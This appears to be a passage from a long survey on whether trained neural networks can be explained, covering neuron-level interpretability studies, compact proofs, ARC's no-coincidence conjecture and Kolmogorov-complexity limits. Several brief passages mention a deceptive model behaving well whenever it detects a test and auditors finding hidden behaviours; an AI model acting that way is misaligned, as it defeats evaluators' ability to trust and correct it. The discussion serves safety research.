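Work outside Goodfire supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the units of sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

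In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still contribute unrelated concepts in different cases.

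The same study found evidence of redundancy, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them, but a small circuit may not capture how the model recalls the fact.

### Readable parts and the account of the whole

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly disputed its implications. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dunefsky, considers the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The MIT Technology Review summary also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called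 the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be right, since someone can label 90% of a machine's parts without knowing how the machine works. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The hardness proofs support the critics on this point. Every neuron has exactly one function in the networks that encode logical formulas and lists of acquaintances, yet these are the networks that make the problems hard. So even showing that every neuron in a trained network is readable would not refute the transfer premise. Evidence against the premise has to be about how the neurons interact, for instance that only a few of them matter at a time.

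Goodfire's sparsity result is evidence of that kind, but it covers only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, the larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

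| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one line per neuron and 40 lines per page, a list of the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would fill about 7,000 pages. An explanation could probably use fewer neurons, because the test keeps those with the strongest activations, which aren't always the most useful, and is meant to preserve everything the model predicts. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, but a complete explanation would also have to cover the rest of the model's behaviour, and the number of neurons needed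 grows with model size.

The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when its shared expert, which processes every token, is counted. The original test left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, though 12% were enough when all the neurons were ranked together.

A researcher could know what each neuron detects and still struggle to work out which neurons influence which. In a transformer, neurons in different layers affect one another through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in this shared channel but not in the neurons. A list of d numbers has only d perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store extra concepts there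 with some interference between them. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs this compression more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

Adolfi and colleagues judged that the experimental evidence was against circuits being easy to find. They were writing before the neuron studies of 2026 and were referring to the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. That record is weak evidence for hardness, because a better method might find good circuits quickly. The neuron studies weaken one reason for pessimism, which was that neurons are too tangled to serve as units. The evidence is still mixed on how large the circuits are and how their parts interact.

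It is also mostly about open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, though at least some of the techniques probably do.

The labour involved also suggests that readable parts are far from a full account. When Anthropic published *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* in 2025, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits its tools found for a prompt of only tens of words. AI agents can now do some of this work, as they did for Goodfire's neuron descriptions.

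Partial readings can be useful before a complete account exists. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

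### Compact proofs

Using an explanation in a proof is one way to test whether it captures the whole computation. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. Running a model on every input proves such a bound without any understanding of how the model works, but it takes about 16.8 million runs for sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63.

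The mechanism allows a shorter proof. Each model has an attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. In simplified form, a proof can group the inputs by their largest and second-largest numbers, which gives about 2,000 groups. For each group, it has to show that the model outputs the largest number even in the worst case.

These worst cases loosen the bound. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points before accounting for small irregularities in the weights, and three of these irregularities can each reduce the lead by up to 4 points. On real inputs they partly cancel and never reduce it by more than 5 points in total, so the model is always right. A proof that treats them separately has to allow for a reduction of 12 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Recovering the guarantee requires either examining more cases, which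 makes the proof longer, or using some further regularity in how the errors combine.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise with no apparent structure, whose worst cases add up across the steps of the computation. A large model has many more steps, so the problem should get worse with size. This is one reason to seek heuristic explanations, which lack the certainty of a proof.

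Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to small networks trained to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. They turned their explanation of these networks into a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks had seemed convincing, but Wu and colleagues couldn't get any meaningful bound on accuracy from them.

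Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) examined a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds these areas to approximate the total. This regularity let them bound the layer's output without checking every input. A neuron's role in this network can be understood only by knowing what the other neurons compute.

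### Training networks to be easier to explain

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Kai Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers. They encouraged weights to become zero and each ReLU to stay either active or inactive for all small changes to an input, so that a verifier would have fewer cases to check. Sparser weights alone made some previously infeasible verification problems feasible, and the more stable ReLUs made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

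Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a similar idea to mechanisms by training small language models in which nearly all weights are zero. Each neuron had only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were small enough for people to follow. Among models of the same size, those with sparser weights performed worse. The researchers had not managed to scale the approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

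A network can also be trained to output its own sufficient reasons. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output a prediction and a score for each input feature. The high-scoring features form the proposed reason. During training, the network runs a second time with those features kept and the others replaced, and it is penalised for wrong predictions, disagreement between the two runs, and long reasons. On image and text classifiers, this produced short and largely faithful reasons much faster than methods that search for a reason afterwards, while predictive accuracy stayed similar.

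The result is consistent with the theorem that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because the theorem concerns a method that must work for every network, while this training selects a network that can find short reasons for its own decisions. Those reasons aren't guaranteed to be the smallest, or even to be sufficient.

How much a reason can be trusted depends partly on what replaced the missing features during training. If they were always replaced with black pixels, the prediction may change when they take other values. Bassan and colleagues also tried random replacements and replacements found by searching for values that would change the prediction. The search is the most demanding of the three methods, but it can miss a combination that changes the prediction. Ruling out every such combination requires a verifier, and that check is coNP-complete in the worst case.

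## Computational irreducibility and the no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers who disagree about how much of a trained network anyone could explain often also disagree about computation in general. Some think that certain processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to run them. Others think that if a computation has a striking property, there is a reason for it that someone could write down and a computer could check. The first view supports the transfer premise and the second undermines it, but nobody has proved either.

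### Processes without a shortcut

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that a fixed rule updates all at once. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. If the row starts with a single black cell, then after 1,024 steps only two cells are black, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and the other 1,024 places to the right. A formula gives the colour of any cell at any step, so there is no need to compute the steps in between.

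Rule 30 is only slightly different. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. From the same start, this rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. If the only way to find the colour of the centre cell after a million steps is to work through all million, the process is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts its outcome with much less work than running it.

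The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computational irreducibility" and extends the idea to trained systems in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* Wolfram used three-colour automata, whose rules have 27 entries, one for each combination of three neighbouring cells. A search started from an empty rule, changed one random entry at a time, and discarded changes that moved the pattern's lifetime further from a target of 40 steps. Different runs reached the target with very different rules, none of which seemed to use a recognisable mechanism. In a related system with a target of 50 steps, Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, but the search normally missed it and found complicated ones that just happened to work. Systems that learned to compute a simple mathematical function looked just as hard to understand.

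Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. People can expect to find "pockets" of reducibility in them, but no general account of how they work.

This is suggestive, but the main evidence against a mechanism is that none is visible in pictures of the computation. The small networks that add numbers and keep the remainder also looked opaque until researchers worked out what each neuron computes. Searching for a lifetime of 40 steps also doesn't favor orderly solutions, whereas a network that has to handle new inputs may need some regularity.

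### Knowing that a chess program will win

Pessimists about interpretability apply computational irreducibility to AI agents. Ecologists often can't predict how an ecosystem will respond to a new climate or an invasive species, even if they can explain afterwards what happened. The pessimists expect an advanced agent and its surroundings to be similar. If they are right, no method, including studying the agent's circuits, is a more efficient way to learn what it will do than running it in the exact environment where it will work. They cite as a warning the Human Brain Project, an expensive European attempt to simulate a brain starting from individual neurons, which fell far short. Biologists' successful predictions come mostly from coarse models. For example, biologists can use a simple evolutionary argument to predict that most species produce about as many sons as daughters, without tracing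 any genes. The pessimists would therefore rather limit what an agent can do than trace its neurons.

The irreducibility argument is weak for a single pass through a network, because anyone who wants the result can run the pass in a fixed and usually small amount of time. The argument matters when the question is about a huge number of inputs or an agent that will act for months.

Critics reply that people can know coarse facts without knowing fine ones. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any human, without running it. But if a researcher found that the program searches through possible continuations and prefers positions from which it usually wins, they could predict that it will beat a human opponent. Similarly, a researcher might find that an agent computes whether it is in a test, and that changing the result changes its behavior.

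The pessimists accept this in principle, but they expect such discoveries to come too slowly and prefer careful experiments in a contained environment. Experiments alone have a weakness, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever it detects a test. Researchers also have much better access to networks than to brains, since they can read every weight and activation and watch the network change throughout training.

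The chess example shows that useful predictions can be feasible despite irreducibility, but it doesn't show which ones are. A coarse question can be as hard as a detailed one. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. The prediction about AlphaZero works because the program's structure explains why it wins. The example doesn't show whether striking behaviour always has such an explanation.

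### The conjecture for reversible circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's proposal into a precise statement.

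The statement concerns logic circuits, which consist of gates like those in a computer chip and are not parts of neural networks. A logic circuit is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. Take reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier, a polynomial-time algorithm that receives a circuit and an advice string and either accepts or rejects, such that:

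- for every circuit with property P, the verifier accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, the verifier accepts no advice string at all.

To see how unlikely P is by chance, suppose that a random circuit matches inputs to outputs like a random shuffle. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. Treating these chances as independent, the probability that none of them does is

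(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so we would expect about 1,024 of these outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Circuits with P are more common than this, because some designs guarantee P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones. The idea behind the conjecture is that every circuit with P has some special structure that a short advice string can describe.

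Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. The proof converts a formula with n variables into a circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula, and flips the last n bits otherwise. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its first n bits satisfy the formula, so the circuit has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If the verifier never accepted a circuit without P, the advice strings would be short proofs of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

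The conjecture avoids this by letting the verifier make mistakes on up to 1% of random circuits. An example shows why it needs this leeway. Suppose a circuit passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating P, so about 37% of such circuits have P by chance. There may be no short way to tell these from the rest. Since the verifier must accept every circuit that has P, it would then have to accept "the first n bits pass through unchanged" as a sufficient reason, even though most circuits of this kind lack P.

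Testing sample inputs cannot replace advice, because with n = 100, only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs would show that a typical circuit lacks P. The Center rejected an earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits with one output bit that is always 1, partly because a verifier could succeed by trying a few random inputs.

If the conjecture is true, it weakens the hardness premise for surprising properties, since each would have a certificate of sorts. But someone still has to find the certificate, and the conjecture doesn't address how long that takes.

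### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Center wants certificates of this kind for neural networks. The surprising property is that a trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and the explanation would identify the structure responsible. People don't need to be able to understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can use it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that formal proof, the obvious standard for such an explanation, is unworkable for large networks. One reason is that the worst cases of many incidental interactions add up, which also loosened the bounds in the compact proofs about small transformers. Another is that it is hard to prove that structure is absent, even when everyone believes there is none. For example, cryptographers treat the output of some hash functions, which scramble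 data, as random without being able to prove that it has no pattern.

A heuristic explanation instead starts from the assumption that there is no structure, gives the best estimate on that basis, and is revised when someone points out structure. Suppose that in an image classifier one neuron detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. Proving that the later neuron responds to curves requires showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. A heuristic explanation treats the signal as intact until someone finds a neuron that cancels it. When the Center estimated the accuracy of the transformers that output the largest number in a sequence, its heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

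The default is risky when the network may have hidden behaviour, because that behaviour could depend on the kind of interaction that the explanation treats as absent. The Center hopes to reduce this risk by searching thoroughly for structure.

The Alignment Research Center measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting. The total surprise is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, plus the surprise that remains once we accept it. The Center's example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs whose gates look random, but which outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each output could be true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

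| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise of each "true" from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps on its own, but together with the last observation, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. The final gate therefore computes "something or its opposite", which is always true.

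This explanation amounts to a proof, but other explanations don't have to. If a network has memorised a list of facts, and no explanation has lower total surprise than the list itself, then the list is a good enough explanation under this method.

### From logic circuits to neural networks

The conjecture would be more relevant to AI if it covered neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the reversible circuits. The probability calculation requires a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they found that deep networks meet this requirement exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard normal distribution.

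ReLU fails this test because it is never negative, and its average is about 0.4. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one such step and 0.49 after two. The correlation keeps rising towards 1, so a deep random network treats different inputs almost alike. Subtracting the average from ReLU's output fixes this. The S-shaped function tanh already has an average of zero.

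In their version of the conjecture, the surprising property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs of a tanh network negative. As worded, this property is too common. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by luck. A verifier that accepts every network with the property therefore can't reject 99% of random networks. A simple fix is to apply the property to only the first half of the outputs, which lowers its probability to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

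Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that if it is false, inscrutable computations may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. The inference to AI models needs a further step, because their networks have random weights and training may make such computations more or less common.

*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the more practical goal the Center has moved to. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. According to the Center's "matching sampling principle", every architecture should have an estimator that does at least as well by analysing the weights. The estimator takes a network's weights and an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, and estimates the network's average output. Given about as much computing time as N runs of the network, it should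 be at least as accurate as averaging N random samples.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, but nothing known about its structure suggests that its average output is above 0. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs and leave its estimate for the rest at 0 until it had a structural reason to change that estimate. The full principle requires the estimates to be accurate, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the network, so that an explanation can't simply state the answer.

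The advantage could be enormous for rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting to observe a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But the content premise requires more than such an estimate, which is an average over inputs and doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on any particular one.

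### Results and obstacles

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that by 2026 the Center had an estimator that beats sampling on networks with random weights. The estimator starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the neurons' means, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes to improve on this work. The Center also has competitive methods for other random problems, such as estimating what share of assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

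Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that the default assumptions miss. The Center reported partial progress in 2025 on very wide two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. But *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that the Center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem involving such structure. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he became the Center's executive director, Christiano (2026) likewise accepts that it can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

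It may be impossible to find the structure from the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. A short explanation of the scrambled program might still exist, such as the original program and a record of the scrambling. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes that finding the explanation this way will take about as much computation as training the network.

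David Matolcsi, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the plan will work. ARC recommends these posts in its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One objection is that some facts have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the deeper reasons lie in American history. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But an explanation that can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to is useless for detecting deception, and Matolcsi sees no clear way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

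He also worries about wasted effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. Matolcsi describes a more basic gap in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, where he recalls being unable to tell outsiders what it means for a heuristic argument to explain a behaviour.

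In 2026, a returning member of the Center replied to the *Obstacles* posts that the plan had since become clearer and bolder. The Center now takes only facts about the data as given, and aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, it should be able to predict how much a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when the program loses its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. The Center also prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This narrows the first objection considerably, but the Center has yet to try the approach on models trained on real data.

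Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals at about 10%.

### Explanations that people can understand

The Center's explanations could succeed without helping anyone understand a network, because they may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. Most interpretability researchers want explanations a person can follow. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the assumption behind this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. They argue that if it is false, explaining networks through their mechanisms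 is intractable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the principle by pointing out that a network can generalise only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. The principle doesn't cover a network that has memorised random labels, because it has no such regularities to find. Their argument supports the claim that there is something to explain, but not the claim that people can understand it. As they note, a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

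### What would refute each view

A single shortcut shows that a particular process is not irreducible with respect to a particular question. Wolfram's broader claim about machine learning is harder to refute, since he can count any successful explanation as another pocket of reducibility. The strongest evidence against it would be a single method that explained many kinds of trained networks well enough to beat sampling, but no such method exists yet. As Christiano points out, the only way to learn how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems is to run it and count. We would expect this if irreducibility were the obstacle, but also if the right methods had not yet been found.

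To refute the no-coincidence conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast verifier that accepts all the circuits with P also accepts more than 1% of random circuits. The Alignment Research Center says that such a result might make it give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and change direction. A proof that the conjecture is true may be out of reach. The Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because they can't rule out that some circuit has P by pure chance. The Center may find out sooner whether its practical programme works, since Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. However, nobody has defined "mechanistic" exactly, so people could disagree about whether a given estimator counts as mechanistic.

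The Principle of Explanatory Optimism would be false if some network generalised well using an algorithm that no person could follow. An explanation that accurately predicted the network's behaviour but was far too long for anyone to grasp would be evidence of this, if it had no shorter equivalent. Repeated failures to understand a network would be weaker evidence, because a new concept might still make the network clear.

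## How short an accurate explanation can be

Unlimited computing time would remove the obstacles caused by intractability, but an accurate explanation might still be too long for anyone to read. Its minimum length depends on how much information the network's behaviour contains.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they contain no pattern that would make a much shorter program possible. For a function, such as the one a network computes, the program must give the right output for every input.

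The exact length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Anyone can turn a Python program into a program in another language by putting a Python interpreter written in that language in front of it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program.

No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a million-bit program, COMPLEXITY, could do this. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, run COMPLEXITY on each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least a billion bits. Such a string exists because there are more strings than programs shorter than a billion bits. But then a program of little more than a million bits would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer version of COMPLEXITY if the threshold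 is raised enough.

Finding a shorter program for an object lowers the estimate of its complexity. Proving that no shorter program exists also requires ruling out the shorter programs that are still running, and it isn't always possible to tell whether those will ever stop.

### Counting the explanations

Most functions have no short exact explanation, and a count shows this without measuring any function's complexity. Ten on-off inputs have 1,024 combinations. A yes-or-no function gives one of two outputs for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ explanations of at most 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text. Each can describe at most one function exactly, so at most one function in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation that short.

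Raising the length limit hardly helps until it allows explanations almost as long as the full table of outputs, which takes 1,024 bits. Explanations of up to 1,000 bits still cover at most one function in about 8 million. This holds whether the explanations are programs, English sentences or diagrams, as long as each has one definite meaning.

Even if some mistakes are allowed, short explanations still fail for almost all functions. By a standard bound, the chance that a given explanation is right about a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs is below 1 in 2¹⁸⁴. It follows that fewer than one function in 2⁸³ has an explanation of up to 100 bits that is this accurate.

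*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a general theory on this kind of argument. Rao treats an AI system as a function and an explanation as a second function that approximates it, and uses the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity as a proxy for how hard it is to understand. Rao mainly asks how small the error can be, on average or in the worst case, if the explanation has at most k bits.

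Two of the results follow from the definitions. A function with complexity C bits has a perfect explanation of C bits, which is its shortest program. Any explanation with lower complexity is wrong for at least one input, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same function.

How much an error on one input matters depends on how the network is used. Suppose a network with 300 on-off inputs outputs 1 for one randomly chosen combination and 0 for the rest. An exact explanation has to include that combination, which takes about 300 bits. "It always outputs 0" is much shorter and is wrong in only one case out of 2³⁰⁰, so random testing would almost certainly miss the mistake. But if an output of 1 triggers a dangerous action and an attacker knows the combination, the short explanation omits the most important fact about the network.

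Rao's result for random functions is too strong as stated. It claims that for nearly all functions of n on-off inputs, every explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation can store three quarters of the table and give the more common answer for all the rest, which makes it wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. Rao's proof still works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the table, which is enough to show that a typical random function has no short explanation that is even roughly right.

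A function is easier to approximate if its output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between inputs. An explanation can then divide the input space into small boxes and store one output for each. Halving the allowed error means halving the width of the boxes, which multiplies their number by 4 if there are two input variables and by about a million if there are 20. If the data all lie on a ten-dimensional surface inside a 1,000-dimensional space, the boxes only have to cover that surface, and halving the error multiplies their number by about a thousand. However, the explanation then applies only to inputs that resemble the data.

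The number of boxes is an upper limit, because many functions have a shorter description. Rao also states a lower limit for every function that changes gradually, but this can't be right, because those functions include constant functions, which can be described exactly in a few bits. Only the hardest functions of this kind need so many boxes.

Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error at the same time. This is plausible if one explanation has to cover everything a model does. But Rao also proposes that regulators specify the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it has to cover, and the error they will tolerate. An explanation that meets such a requirement can be short even if the whole model has no short description.

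### Trained networks are not random functions

A network with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes. The weights and a short program for running the network determine its output for every input, so its complexity can't be much more than 14 gigabytes. A table of its outputs for every possible input would be far longer. The network is therefore one of the rare exceptions that the counting argument allows, and the results for random functions don't apply to it.

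Still, 14 gigabytes of plain text would fill about 23,000 books of 300 pages. Nobody knows how much shorter an exact description could be. Counting the possible settings of the weights doesn't settle the question, because many settings give the same function and training doesn't choose among them at random. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs. Engineers can compress the weights to show that an exact description can be shorter than 14 gigabytes, but they have no general way to find the length of the shortest one.

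Even a very short description of a network might not help people understand it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. If its training were exactly repeatable, a program containing only the rules of chess, the training procedure and a starting number for its random choices would reproduce all of the network's weights. This program would probably be much shorter than the list of weights, but a chess player who studied it would learn almost nothing about why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

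The training program counts as a short description of the network because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long the program takes to run. This makes it a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. It does set a minimum length for an exact description, but a readable explanation may have to be much longer.

### Accurate or understandable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both completely accurate and understandable. In one example, a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation listing all hundred facts and every weight would be useless to the applicant, but one naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have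 changed the result.

To show that this problem is unavoidable, Yampolskiy represents each decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a whole number. No method can shorten every number without losing information. This is the counting argument again, and it proves only that some numbers have no shorter description, not that the decisions of real systems correspond to such numbers. An explanation of one decision can also leave out the parts of the model that don't affect that decision.

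Even in the mortgage example, a short explanation could be exactly right. If two facts settle the decision whatever the other 98 are, those two form a sufficient reason. Yampolskiy gives another counterexample, a hypothetical chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Yet the paper ends by claiming that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable", which goes well beyond its earlier claim about certain decisions. Yampolskiy's later survey with Brcic lists both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as unproven.

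Yampolskiy also applies Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof, because he takes an ideal explanation to be a proof that the decision was correct. But an explanation of why a system made a decision doesn't have to prove the decision correct. The record of the computation is always such an explanation, at least in the strict sense, even if nobody can prove that the decision was the best one.

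People can understand a long, exact explanation if they can take it in one part at a time. Engineers understand computer chips this way. "This block adds two 64-bit numbers" exactly describes what hundreds of logic gates do together, and an engineer who wants more detail can look inside the block. The counting argument still applies, because the descriptions at every level together are at least as long as the shortest exact description of the chip. This approach works only if the parts can be described separately, and the evidence on whether that is true of trained networks is mixed.

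Another way is to answer questions as they come up. Running the network once shows exactly whether the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant earned £5,000 more, and the answer is a single bit. A list of answers to all such questions might fill a library, but nobody needs the list. The question of whether any change in the other 98 facts could reverse the decision also has a one-bit answer, but questions like this are intractable when finding the answer would take an impractically long time, as it may here.

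### Explanations that rule something out

A short explanation can also fail by giving people no information they can rely on. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that a program computes for a single decision after a model has made it. The paper examines whether such an explanation narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs.

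Suppose a person knows that a model with one input is a straight line and that it outputs 5 when the input is 2. Many lines are still possible. An explanation that gives the slope at that point as 3 is informative because it leaves only one possible line.

Now suppose the person knows only that the model is some smooth curve. A curve can pass through the point with slope 3, turn immediately, and go through any finite list of other points. The slope therefore doesn't rule out any combination of outputs on a random sample of other inputs, however large. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation uninformative.

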